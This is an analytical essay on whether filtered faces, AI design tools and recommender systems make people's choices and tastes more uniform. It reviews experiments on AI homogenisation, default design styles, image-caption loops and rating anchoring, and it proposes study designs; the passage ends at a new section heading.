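Cosmetic surgeons might be the first to notice if altered images change what people want for themselves. Landymore's *People Are Getting Plastic Surgery to Look More AI-Generated* repeats accounts from several surgeons and dermatologists in Business Insider. Rachel Westbay, a cosmetic dermatologist in New York, had a patient who brought in a ChatGPT-made picture of herself with huge, doll-like eyes. Westbay described the AI look as a "Bratz doll" face, with huge lips, even bigger eyes and a chiselled jaw. The Manhattan surgeon Sachin Shridharani recalled a woman in her 70s who brought an AI-generated photo of herself and asked for a "surgical time machine".

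The doctors say such requests are becoming more common, but none gives a number. One of the two patients had a picture that leaned towards a stock look, while the other's showed her younger self. If most AI pictures were like the second, patients could all bring AI images and still ask for different faces.

Landymore also mentions a survey by Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, in which patients who had used AI to touch up their photos had significantly higher expectations of surgery. This is stronger evidence than an anecdote, but it measures how much people expect, not which face they want. It's also unclear whether using AI raised their expectations, because people who already have high hopes may be more likely to try AI pictures before an appointment. National counts of Botox and filler treatments don't show which face people want either.

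Clinics could settle much of this by keeping every reference picture that patients bring in and recording its source. Researchers could then check whether the changes patients request with AI pictures are more alike than those they requested with the celebrity photographs they brought before.

### Labels and age limits

Several countries require labels on retouched advertising. Israel's law took effect in 2013 and France's in 2017, and both concern models whose figures have been altered. Since July 2022, Norway has required advertisers and paid influencers to label pictures in which they have changed a person's body shape, size or skin. These rules cover only advertising, so they leave out most of what people see on their phones, such as filtered selfies posted by friends.

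The labels don't seem to help much where they do apply. The psychologist Marika Tiggemann, who has run many of the experiments, concluded in a 2022 review that disclaimer labels generally fail to protect women's satisfaction with their bodies. In an eye-tracking experiment by her group, a label that named the altered body part drew women's eyes to that part.

Those experiments measured body image, so they don't directly show whether a label prevents a change of taste. The adaptation experiments give some reason to doubt that it does. Buerling and colleagues blurred and sharpened faces enough for the changes to be obvious, and told participants to rely on what they already knew of each celebrity, yet the altered faces influenced their choices. If adaptation doesn't depend on believing a picture is real, telling people it's fake probably won't stop it.

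Age limits are meant to keep young people from using the filters at all. In November 2024, TikTok announced that it would block under-18s from effects that alter their looks, such as enlarged eyes or smoothed skin, while allowing obviously joking effects such as animal ears. Australia went further in December 2025, when it began requiring the largest social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

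There seems to be no good experiment on whether limiting filters changes how teenagers feel or what they like. A rule like TikTok's stops a 15-year-old from applying a filter but not from watching adults who use one. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz found that using a filter harmed body image more than watching someone else use it, so the rule may address the larger cause of that harm, although all their participants were adults. The rule would do less to prevent adaptation, which only requires seeing altered faces.

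## Do AI design tools make people's work more alike?

AI tools seem to make people's work a little more alike. Most of the evidence comes from writing and brainstorming, though, and researchers have studied posters, websites and rooms much less. Nearly all the evidence is about how similar people's work becomes, and only a little is about whether their tastes change.

### How large the effect is

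The best overall estimate comes from a meta-analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), in which de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who used generative AI with people who worked alone. Many of the studies converted texts into embeddings and measured the distances between them, while others had experts judge the variety. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that work made with AI was more alike, with an average effect of *d* = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation.

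Suppose we pick one AI-assisted piece of work and one unassisted piece at random, and score each by how closely it resembles the rest of its own group. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the AI-assisted piece will have the higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The formula for this probability is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

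The effect depends on the task. It was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). The analysis found no clear differences among writing, visual art and very open tasks such as listing uses for a paperclip. A commercial design brief is more like the transport problem, since a bakery's logo has to suggest a bakery, so the average may understate the effect on such work.

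De Rooij and Biskjaer also looked at studies of essays and visual artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and found a small but significant fall in the diversity of ideas. Only a few studies contributed to that result, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of AI from other changes in those years. Visual art was one of the four kinds of task, but the review mainly covers text tools, so the 59% figure mostly reflects work with text.

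The researchers argue that an effect this subtle could still matter because so many people use similar systems. Scale by itself doesn't make any two AI-assisted designs more alike, but it does change the mix of work in circulation, and not always in the direction one would expect. Let *p* be the share of designers who use AI, *V*ₕ the variance of unassisted designs on some feature, *V*ₐ the variance of AI-assisted ones, and *D* the difference between the two groups' averages. The variance of all designs together is

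(1 − *p*)*V*ₕ + *pV*ₐ + *p*(1 − *p*)*D*².

The table uses invented values of *V*ₕ = 10, *V*ₐ = 8 and *D* = 3.

| Share of designers using AI | Variance of all designs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 |
| 50% | 11.3 |
| 90% | 9.0 |
| 100% | 8.0 |

At first, AI adds a new style to the existing ones, so overall variety rises even though AI users' designs are already more alike. Variety falls only once most designers use the tools. The initial rise depends on AI-assisted work differing from other work on average, which it does to some extent. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, found that AI drafts of short stories formed a separate cluster from stories written by people, although users' edits brought the final versions closer to the human-written ones.

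### One model's defaults

Someone who asks for "a website for my café" leaves nearly every design decision to the model, which tends to choose combinations of colours, fonts and layout that its training has made likely for such a request. Random sampling varies the details, but the results remain broadly similar. Two café owners with very different tastes may type almost the same words and get versions of the same design, because neither has described their tastes to the model. Training on aesthetic scores can strengthen this tendency towards a default design, but the tendency can exist without it.

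"Vibe coding" means building software by describing the result in ordinary language and letting AI write the code. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried six popular vibe coding tools for making websites. Only Replit asked for more detail when a prompt was too short. In one example, AI models gave a Japanese site a sparse, minimalist layout and justified it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design is often dense with information. The example shows that a default can override a regional style, but the paper analyses risks and doesn't count how many finished sites look alike.

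Anthropic tells developers that its model Claude Opus 4.8 has a "consistent default house style" for websites, with a cream or off-white background, serif headlines, italics for emphasis and a terracotta or amber accent. Tessl's *frontend design*, a copy of Anthropic's design instructions for Claude, adds that the terracotta is often close to Anthropic's own accent colour, so a business that accepts the defaults may end up with a website in colours like Anthropic's.

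Anthropic has tried to steer Claude away from design clichés. In 2025, Rajasekaran warned developers in *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* that without guidance Claude "tends toward generic, conservative designs", and Anthropic's *Frontend Design* describes a plugin meant to avoid purple gradients and stock fonts. But one version of the plugin's instructions, also titled *Frontend Design*, lists three looks around which AI designs now cluster: a cream one, a near-black page with one acid-green or vermilion accent, and a newspaper-like layout with thin rules. Telling every copy of a model to avoid the same cliché could move its users together to another one. Anthropic has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, so these documents are credible, but they can't show how many published sites keep the default look.

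As with ratings of faces, switching to another company's model may not add much variety. Dolan describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same tests of verbal creativity. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. When Wenger and Kenett increased the randomness of the chatbots' output, they got nonsense.

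### Fixing on the first example

An AI proposal can influence people's work even if they don't accept it. Design fixation is the tendency to keep returning to an example, often without noticing, instead of exploring other possibilities. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research on the effects of using AI, describes an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people sketched visual ideas. Those who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied and less original designs than those who used Google Image Search or no aid, and they often copied elements of the AI pictures.

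Fixation is much older than AI, and it doesn't necessarily make different people's work alike. In the formula *x* + *w*(*T* − *x*), *T* is now the first example a designer sees and *w* is how strongly they fix on it. Ten designers who each fix on a different magazine cutting have ten different targets, but if all ten ask the same model, their targets are close together and fixation pulls their designs towards one another. This may be part of why image search did better, since a page of search results usually shows work by many different people.

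Offering several AI designs at once may add less variety to people's work than expected. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) proposes that people looking at a grid of AI designs form an impression of the average one and tend to choose options near it, even when they are trying to choose something creative. If so, a more varied grid could still lead to conservative choices.

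Developers can also build tools that work against fixation. *FocusGen* (2026) describes a simulated focus group in which AI personas with different backgrounds and aesthetic preferences each propose designs. Sixteen creative professionals tried it, and it led some to ideas they hadn't anticipated, such as caffeine molecules on a coffee poster. This suggests the tool could widen a designer's range, but if thousands of designers consulted the same simulated group, many could end up putting caffeine molecules on their coffee posters.

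### Advertisements made with and without AI

In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more realistic experiments on visual design. They asked 36 people, mostly design students or recent graduates, to make social media advertisements for a research lab at the University of Washington. Each person had one 25-minute session with ChatGPT and one without AI, in which most used Photoshop, Figma or Canva and could search for stock images. Half started with the ChatGPT session.

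The participants produced 105 usable advertisements. Five members of the lab, acting as clients, rated all of them, and 155 online volunteers rated ten each, without knowing which ones involved AI. The table shows the estimated effect of AI support on the ratings, and asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Rating | Clients | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | +0.81* | +0.90* |
| Weird | +1.30* | +0.66* |
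| Visually appealing | +0.26 | +0.45* |
| Useful | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Represents the lab well | −0.19 | not asked |

AI made the advertisements more novel but no more useful, meaning that clients did not expect them to perform better and volunteers were no more likely to click on them. Clients liked the bright colours and striking pictures but complained of clutter, illegible text and, in one case, an unexplained picture of teenagers hugging.

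The higher ratings for weirdness don't rule out homogenization, just as filtered faces can seem unusual and still resemble one another. Only about five of each volunteer's ten advertisements came from the AI sessions, and an AI-made advertisement full of cute robots can look odd beside ordinary advertising even if it is quite typical of AI-made work.

Fu and colleagues noticed that very bright colours and complicated compositions kept recurring in the AI-supported advertisements and took this as a hint of a common "AI style", but they didn't measure how similar the advertisements were. Since the designs already exist, it would take little extra work to check, using embedding distance or human judges, whether the 53 AI-supported ones are more similar to each other than the 52 others are.

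Designs made without AI also reflect more than individual taste. One client complained that some unassisted designs overused stock pictures of white human hands with white robot hands, and clients praised AI-supported designs for showing a more diverse group of children. Designers were sharing sources long before ChatGPT, so AI makes their work more alike only if its output is more uniform than a stock photo library.

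### A loop of pictures and captions

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator in a loop with a model that describes images, to see where AI systems drift without human input.

1. A language model wrote short scene descriptions, and a search procedure picked out 100 that differed widely from one another.
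2. The image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew a picture from one of these descriptions.
3. The second model, LLaVA, described the picture "in vivid, artistic terms" in at most 50 words.
4. Stable Diffusion XL drew a new picture from that description alone, and the process continued for 100 rounds.

The researchers ran each of the 100 starting descriptions at seven randomness settings, for 700 runs in total. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a fragile peace deal. Its pictures then showed people reading in a library, and finally a luxurious red room with nobody in it.

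Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups and called the results "visual elevator music". The groups included stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night, palatial interiors, rustic buildings, pastoral villages, food and domestic scenes, and sport.

The number 12 deserves some caution because the sorting method divides any collection into groups, even one that hasn't converged. The method gave higher numbers, mostly between 15 and 20, when the researchers analysed the 100 runs at each setting separately, and "landscapes and animals" is a broad category. The pictures are more persuasive, since the same bridge, lone tree and room with three tall windows appear at the end of runs that began with unrelated scenes.

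The team repeated the test with every combination of four image generators and four describing models, and the pictures again ended in clusters of generic scenes. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, while the choice of generator accounted for only 0.2%. This suggests that much depends on which details the describing model keeps in 50 words. Asking for "artistic" descriptions may also have favoured subjects such as lighthouses over more mundane ones. Hintze mostly blames the training data, and Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* quotes Hintze as saying that the common denominator is "what we take pictures of".

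Nobody chose anything in these loops. Someone who wanted a picture of a prime minister would have objected when he disappeared, and could have put him back. Elgammal (2026), in *'Visual elevator music'*, accepts that most people don't use AI this way, but argues that the loop shows what the systems preserve when nobody intervenes. That's a fair defence of the experiment, and the result matters for automated pipelines in which one model captions pictures and another redraws them. But Elgammal's conclusion that cultural stagnation is "already happening" goes well beyond what the experiment shows. People might correct the drift or strengthen it by picking the most familiar option each time, and an experiment without people can't show which.

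The loop also involved no new training. Hintze and colleagues cite separate research showing that models trained on the output of earlier models lose the rarer kinds of content. People who post AI-assisted designs could contribute to this, since later models may learn from those designs. How much variety future generators lose will depend on how much human-made work developers keep in the training data.

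### Paying people to be original

Most experiments give participants little reason to avoid the obvious answer. Jo and Raghavan suspected that this exaggerates the effect of AI, and tested this with two writing tasks. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote pitches of about 100 words for a digital camera. Half the participants in each task could freely use an AI assistant. Separately, half could earn a bonus for being among the most original, and the other half for meeting a standard of technical quality.

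The AI's first full drafts were very similar, with many stories opening on some version of "I woke up". Participants rarely submitted them unchanged. The first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts, as measured by embeddings. But AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than unassisted ones in 19 of 28 comparisons.

Rewarding originality restored part of the lost diversity. In the camera task, AI users' texts were significantly more varied on six of seven embedding measures when the bonus was for originality. In the story task, their texts were also more varied on most measures, but the differences weren't significant. AI users didn't reach the diversity of people writing alone in either task.

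Participants who were paid for originality mostly achieved it by keeping less of the AI's text. In the camera task, typically 67% of the short phrases came from the AI with the originality bonus, compared with 87% with the quality bonus. More elaborate prompts didn't seem to help much. People with more AI experience kept more of its text, which suggests that users may not learn to resist the defaults, although people who like AI writing may simply use AI more.

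The originality bonus also had a limited number of winners, whereas anyone who wrote well enough could earn the quality bonus, so competition may account for some of the difference. In the story task, AI users' wording became about as varied as other people's, but their stories were still more alike on the embedding measures, which also reflect meaning and style. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that AI generally increases variety on the surface while making the underlying ideas more alike. The visual equivalent would be ten café websites with different colours and the same layout.

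These experiments used text, but the incentive probably matters at least as much in design. An advertising agency has to make its client stand out, so it has a reason to reject the first proposal. Someone redecorating a living room usually wants it to look nice and doesn't mind if other people have the same shelves.

### After the tool is gone

If AI changes how people think about design, their work should stay similar after they stop using it. De Rooij and Biskjaer examined a subset of studies that gave participants a new task without AI, and Dolan reports that the participants' work was still similar. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because it comes from only a few studies.

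Fu and colleagues tested their participants straight after each session by asking for unusual uses of everyday objects. Overall, having just used AI made no significant difference. The 12 people who had never designed with AI before came up with more uses after the AI session (14.3 on average, against 12.5) and more kinds of use. This is consistent with the meta-analysis, because a person can have more ideas while those ideas overlap more with other people's. The advertisements can also be used to test for a carry-over, since half the participants made their unassisted designs just after using ChatGPT and the other half made theirs before. If fixation persists, the unassisted designs made after using ChatGPT should be more alike than those made before.

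Even a lasting similarity in people's ideas wouldn't show that their preferences had changed. A designer may reuse a trick from an AI session because it's quick. None of these experiments asked people what they liked both before and after using a tool. The meta-analysis pooled measures of what people produced. Fu and colleagues suggest that odd AI visuals could shape new designers' taste over time, but they didn't test this.

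They came closest by asking each participant to name their own best advertisement. Seventeen chose one made with AI and 19 chose one made without. A single choice can't show whether anyone's taste had changed, but designers who had just used ChatGPT showed no general preference for the results. Many of Jo and Raghavan's participants were dissatisfied with the AI's first drafts and described rewriting them in their own voice. So people can keep their own preferences after a session with an AI tool, at least when they have reason to care about the result.

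Months of use might affect people differently from a 25-minute session, because someone who builds websites with AI every day sees far more of its default style. The experiments on altered faces show that repeated viewing can change what people find attractive, at least briefly. To test this for design, researchers could ask new users and non-users to choose between pairs of unlabelled page designs, then repeat the test six months later to see whether only the users' preferences had shifted towards cream backgrounds and serif headlines.

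## Do recommenders change tastes or only choices?

Recommenders change what people choose, and the scores they display change how people rate things. There is much less evidence that recommenders have a lasting effect on what people like, partly because researchers rarely test people again after the recommendations stop.

These three effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman uses a home-decoration app that mostly shows cream sofas, and she buys one, although she would have picked a green one from a full catalogue. If this happens to many users, their choices concentrate on fewer items. The app might also display "4.8 stars for you" beside a sofa she would have given 4, and she gives it 4.3, so her stated rating has moved towards the displayed one. Or she might delete the app, look through a full catalogue a year later and choose cream because she now likes it best. Only the last case is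 a preference shift, and the app caused it only if she would otherwise still have preferred green.

### A craze without any change of taste

Choices can concentrate even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose people like pale wood and dark wood equally and are equally likely to click on either when an app shows it. By chance, pale wood gets 55% of the first clicks. The app then shows each style in proportion to the square of its clicks in the previous round. The squares of 55 and 45 are 3,025 and 2,025, so pale wood gets 3,025 of every 5,050 places, or 60%, and the same share of the next clicks. Over the next two rounds, its share rises to 69% and then 83%.

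These clicks would look like a growing taste for pale wood. But if the app went back to showing equal numbers of both, the clicks would immediately return to about half and half.

If *s* is the leading style's share of clicks, its share in the next round is *s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²). Each round squares the ratio between the two styles' clicks, so any lead grows. If the app showed styles in proportion to past clicks, pale wood would stay at about 55%. Real recommenders don't use this exact formula, but a ranked list has a similar effect when the item with slightly more clicks gets the top place and most of the attention.

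Which style wins also depends on luck. Dark wood would take over in a city where it happened to get 55% of the first clicks. If the app runs a separate loop for each user, some people will end up seeing mostly pale rooms and others mostly dark ones. Each person's choices then become less varied while the differences between people grow.

### Forty-eight unknown songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts produced this kind of loop with real people. They built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded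 each song.

In one experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In another, the songs in the eight worlds appeared in a column with the most downloaded at the top. The table shows how unequal the downloads were, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. The figures come from a reanalysis, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

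| Layout | Without download counts | With download counts |
|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Column, sorted by downloads where counts were visible | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Showing download counts made success more unequal, and the effect was much larger when popular songs were also displayed more prominently. The worlds produced different hits, although they all began with the same songs and no downloads. Songs that did best when listeners couldn't see download counts rarely failed in these worlds, and those that did worst rarely became hits, but almost any other result was possible. Someone who saw only one world would think its members shared a taste for its hits, even though similar people in another world had chosen different ones.

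Krumme and colleagues argue that popularity affected what people tried but not what they thought of it. In their model, a listener picks a song partly by its position and download count, then downloads it with a probability that depends only on the song. The model gave a Gini coefficient of 0.52 for the sorted column, almost the same as the observed value. But a good fit doesn't prove that popularity had no effect on liking. A more direct check would compare how often listeners downloaded the same song in worlds where it was a hit and worlds where it flopped.

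Listeners can benefit even as their choices become more concentrated. When Krumme and colleagues ran their model for 100,000 listens instead of about 2,500, the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69, but downloads also rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 listens. The simulated listeners converged on songs that people were more likely to want. The model gives all listeners the same taste, though, so it can't show what happens to someone who dislikes the hits.

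In a later experiment with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers displayed the songs' true popularity in reverse. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal didn't hold for the market as a whole.

### When the screen already shows a rating

Recommenders often display a prediction of how much the user will like something. Cosley and colleagues tested how these predictions affect film ratings in *Is seeing believing?* (2003). People who rated films again without seeing a prediction mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When the screen showed a "predicted" rating one point above or below their original one, their new ratings tended to shift toward it. They had already seen the films, so the prediction couldn't have changed how much they enjoyed watching them. It may have changed their memory of the films, or only the ratings they gave.

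*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in workshop proceedings edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011) reports experiments on people who were watching or reading something for the first time. In one, 216 people watched the same 23-minute comedy episode, and most of them saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5 before rating it. A second experiment used predictions from a real recommender, which the researchers raised or lowered.

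A third experiment used jokes and varied the size of the false adjustment. The table shows how far people's ratings were, on average, from the recommender's original prediction.

| Points added to the prediction on screen | Actual rating minus original prediction |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| 0 | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | +0.07 |
| +1.0 | +0.28 |
| +1.5 | +0.53 |

Ratings moved by about 0.35 points for each point of adjustment to the number on the screen. The correlation between the adjustment and the change in a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people apparently shifted their ratings in the opposite direction.

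The formula *x* + *w*(*T* − *x*) describes the pull of a displayed rating, *T*, on the rating a person would otherwise give, *x*, with *w* at about 0.35. If a website shows everyone the same average score, the gaps between people's stated ratings should shrink by about a third, but personalised predictions needn't have that effect.

Showing people predicted ratings can also make a recommender look more accurate than it is. If it predicts a 4 for someone who would have given a 3, and seeing that prediction raises the person's rating to 3.35, the error falls from 1 to 0.65. The recommender then learns from the inflated rating.

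The journal version of this research, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, has a title that goes further than the measurements, because participants rated the programme or joke immediately after watching or reading it. To find out whether they actually liked it more, the researchers would have needed to ask again some weeks later, without a number on the screen.

People also sometimes push back against a displayed score. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on more than 100,000 comments on a discussion site, in which Muchnik and colleagues gave some comments, chosen at random, a false upvote or downvote. False upvotes attracted more upvotes, while false downvotes attracted both more downvotes and enough extra upvotes to cancel out the extra downvotes.

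### A recommender that learns from its own effects

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a recommender that repeatedly learns from choices it has influenced. Each simulated community had 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared at each step, and each user chose one item based on a nearly accurate estimate of how much they would enjoy it and on how high it appeared in their list of recommendations.

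The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender. One ranked items by popularity, one matched items' attributes to each user's tastes, one used the choices of friends, and one used patterns in everybody's choices. They also included a random recommender and an ideal one that had perfect information about what each user would enjoy. In one version of the simulation, they trained the recommenders once, on choices made before any recommendations. In another, they retrained them at every step on all the choices so far.

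To measure how similar two users' choices were, Chaney and colleagues divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people each chose 50 items and 20 were the same, they chose 80 different items between them, and the similarity is 20/80, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same things, so the researchers compared each result with the similarity under the ideal recommender.

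When the recommenders learned only once, users with similar tastes became slightly more alike for a while than they would have with the ideal recommender, then returned to its level. When the recommenders kept learning, all except the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and this extra similarity kept growing without users enjoying their choices more. The popularity recommender made randomly paired users the most alike, and the attribute-matching recommender had the smallest effect apart from the random one.

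Users whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's tended to enjoy their choices less. This fits the worry that recommenders serve people with unusual tastes badly. The damage may be partly avoidable, since a preliminary test found that giving different weights to the recorded choices could both increase enjoyment and reduce similarity.

The simulation shows that a recommender designed to serve each person's existing taste can still make people's behaviour converge. It can't show whether recommenders change taste, because it holds tastes fixed.

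### After a campaign or a personalised feed stops

A large field experiment on a video platform shows how easily a change in the recommender can be mistaken for a change in users' tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examined the long-term effects of a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and this effect continued after the campaign ended. Someone who looked only at viewing figures might have concluded that the campaign had changed what people liked.

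The researchers attribute the lasting effect mainly to the recommender, which had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign. Part of their evidence is that the mix of video categories in users' feeds had changed. Some users' tastes may have changed too, but engagement figures can't establish that. An experiment that stops promoting a style but keeps the same recommender therefore doesn't necessarily end the treatment, because the recommender may still be showing people more of that style.

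*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that removed personalisation from some users' feeds. Those who had previously seen the most toxic posts viewed 23% fewer posts, while those who had seen the fewest didn't cut back. This suggests that people with unusual preferences didn't simply adopt the taste of the average feed. But the experiment can't show where their preferences came from, and years of personalised recommendations could have helped form them. A liking for hostile posts may also be harder to change than a taste in furniture.

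Most of the field evidence concerns music and video, with much less on clothes, rooms or faces. People may care more about what others think of how they look or decorate than of what they watch, which they can keep private.

### Hearing more kinds of music

Some evidence suggests that recommenders widen what people try. CNRS News describes a study that compared what users of the streaming service Deezer heard with the playlists of about 30 popular French radio stations. Users who often followed Deezer's algorithm heard more varied music than most of the stations played, and the songs were less popular.

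Radio is a useful comparison for judging whether recommenders are more uniform than older media, because a station plays the same songs to all its listeners, while a personalised service can play different ones to each. But the comparison doesn't show that recommenders made anyone more adventurous. People who already like obscure music may use recommenders more, and without them might have explored a record shop instead of listening to the radio.

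*Algorithmically Created Cultural Tastes*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that recommenders generally reduced the range of genres people listened to. The fall was largest among users who began with broad tastes, while those with narrow tastes branched out somewhat, mostly into related genres. Some of the difference between these groups, though not the overall fall, could appear without any recommender, because people who happened to listen to unusually many genres at the start will probably listen to fewer later, and those who began with unusually few will probably listen to more.

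Trying more things can change taste, since people often need to encounter something unfamiliar several times before they like it. Samsun Knight imagines a recommender in 1978 that tests early hip-hop on fans of disco and funk. They don't respond much, so the recommender correctly predicts that they won't enjoy hip-hop yet and stops playing it, and they never hear enough to start liking it.

But human gatekeepers can be just as impatient as recommenders. By Knight's own account, Black radio stations also kept hip-hop at a distance for years, and it still became America's best-selling genre two decades later. A recommender would differ mainly if it controlled most music discovery and left fans few other ways to spread the music they liked. PsyPost's *recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring new research suggests* describes simulations in which recommenders also failed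 to give users a rest from things they liked, so the users grew tired of those things.

People may also discover what they liked all along. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) develops a theory in which people have stable preferences but have to learn them from experience. What they learn depends on which features appear together. If an app always shows cream sofas in large, sunny rooms, a user may conclude that she loves cream when she really loves sunlight. Seeing the sofa in a dark flat would help her tell which one she loves. So a recommender can help people discover their tastes or keep them mistaken about them, and both can look like a change of taste.

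### What behaviour logs leave out

A behaviour log records what people clicked, played or bought. It can show that someone chose pale wood more often this year than last, but not whether they would have done so if offered the same options both years. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) points out that a user who never clicked on an item may have disliked it or never seen it.

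An audit of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), is an extreme example. Its test accounts each searched for a topic and watched 25 videos about it, then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching any on the topic and skipping the rest. The cooking account's feed contained 89 cooking videos, the betting account's contained 89 betting videos and the fitness account's contained 76 fitness videos. The accounts had no tastes and were only following a rule, but their logs would seem to show three people with strong interests.

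Recording everything the system displayed would help but wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose half of an app's users click on 10% of the pale rooms they see and the other half click on 30%. If the app shows pale rooms equally to everyone, the overall click rate is 20%. If it learns who likes them and shows them only to the half who click more, the rate rises to 30%, although nobody's taste has changed.

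*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes how an item's clicks depend on the alternatives a recommender shows beside it. A green sofa, for example, may get more clicks among ugly sofas than among beautiful ones.

Recommenders may even change which items exist. *Music Ex Machina* links streaming services and their recommenders to a 40-second fall in the average length of songs on America's main hit chart since 2010. If musicians now release shorter songs, people will play shorter songs whether or not they prefer them. The figure covers streaming and recommenders together, so it doesn't show how much the recommenders contributed.

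Better comparisons can make logs more informative. *Before They Were Cool* (2026) used listening records from 2005 to 2013 to study what early fans do when an artist suddenly becomes popular. It compared artists whose popularity surged without a new album to similar artists. The researchers acknowledge that new listeners don't arrive at random, and that they observed what people played, not the tastes people chose to display. They suggest using events whose timing is closer to random, such as a broadcast that reaches some regions before others.

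Experiments with simulated users can't establish whether recommenders change human tastes either. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 AI agents saw recommendations only for action and horror films and later tended to rate those genres higher. The agents may have reproduced descriptions of human behavior from their training data, or followed the pattern of films in front of them. Neither would show that human viewers change in this way.

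### Testing people after the feed is gone

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wrote that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". They focused mainly on training recommenders to avoid such shifts, but they also suggested a random recommender as a rough substitute for having none, which makes it a practical no-AI baseline.

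An experiment on room styles could separate the three effects in five steps.

1. New users of an app rate the same 60 photographs of rooms, with no scores or popularity figures on the screen.
2. The researchers randomly assign each user to a feed that favours pale wood, a feed that favours dark wood or a random feed. Within each group, half the users see displayed ratings and half don't.
3. After three months, the researchers delete everything the recommender has learned about each user and turn off the displayed ratings.
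4. Everyone gets the same balanced feed for a month.
5. Everyone rates the original photographs again, along with new rooms in the same styles, and chooses from an equal selection of both.

| What the recommender changed | During the three months | At the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | More clicks on the favoured style | No difference between groups |
| Stated ratings only | Ratings closer to the displayed ones | No difference between groups |
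| Liking | More clicks or higher ratings for the favoured style | Each group still prefers its favoured style more than the random group does |

The month-long wait is necessary because the effects of seeing distorted faces have lasted at least a week. Ratings of the new photographs would show whether people had come to like a style or had only become attached to particular pictures. Asking people how sure they were of each rating could help distinguish discovering a preference from changing one they already knew well.

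Researchers already have some of the necessary tools. *WatchLens* (2026) is a platform for experiments on video recommendations. In one test with 1,000 short videos, people returned to the main feed more often when the next recommendations came from five categories than when they all came from one. That test measured viewing behaviour, but researchers could add ratings before and after it to check for changes in taste.

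To test for narrowing, the experiment would need two more groups, one with a personalised feed and one where everybody sees the same popular rooms. Researchers could then compare how much people's ratings differed within each group. If tastes narrowed only in the group that saw the same rooms, the cause would be the shared selection, not recommendation in general.

If the experiment simply compared two equal groups, it would need about 1,600 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation at the usual significance level. The researchers would also have to retest people who stopped using the app. If people with unusual tastes left because the popular rooms bored them, the remaining users would look more alike even if nobody's tastes had changed.

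## Which preferences should a system serve if it shapes them?

Suppose the experiment on room styles found that three months of pale rooms had made people like pale wood. The app's developers would then have two conflicting sets of ratings for each user, one from before the feed and one from after. They couldn't decide which set to use in choosing the next rooms just by following the rule "give people what they prefer", because users' current preferences depend on what the app showed them.

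Developers can't wait for the results of that experiment before choosing which preferences to serve. A system that learns from feedback scores its behaviour by someone's preferences at some moment, so its developers have picked a moment even if they never thought about it.

### Why it pays to make people easier to please

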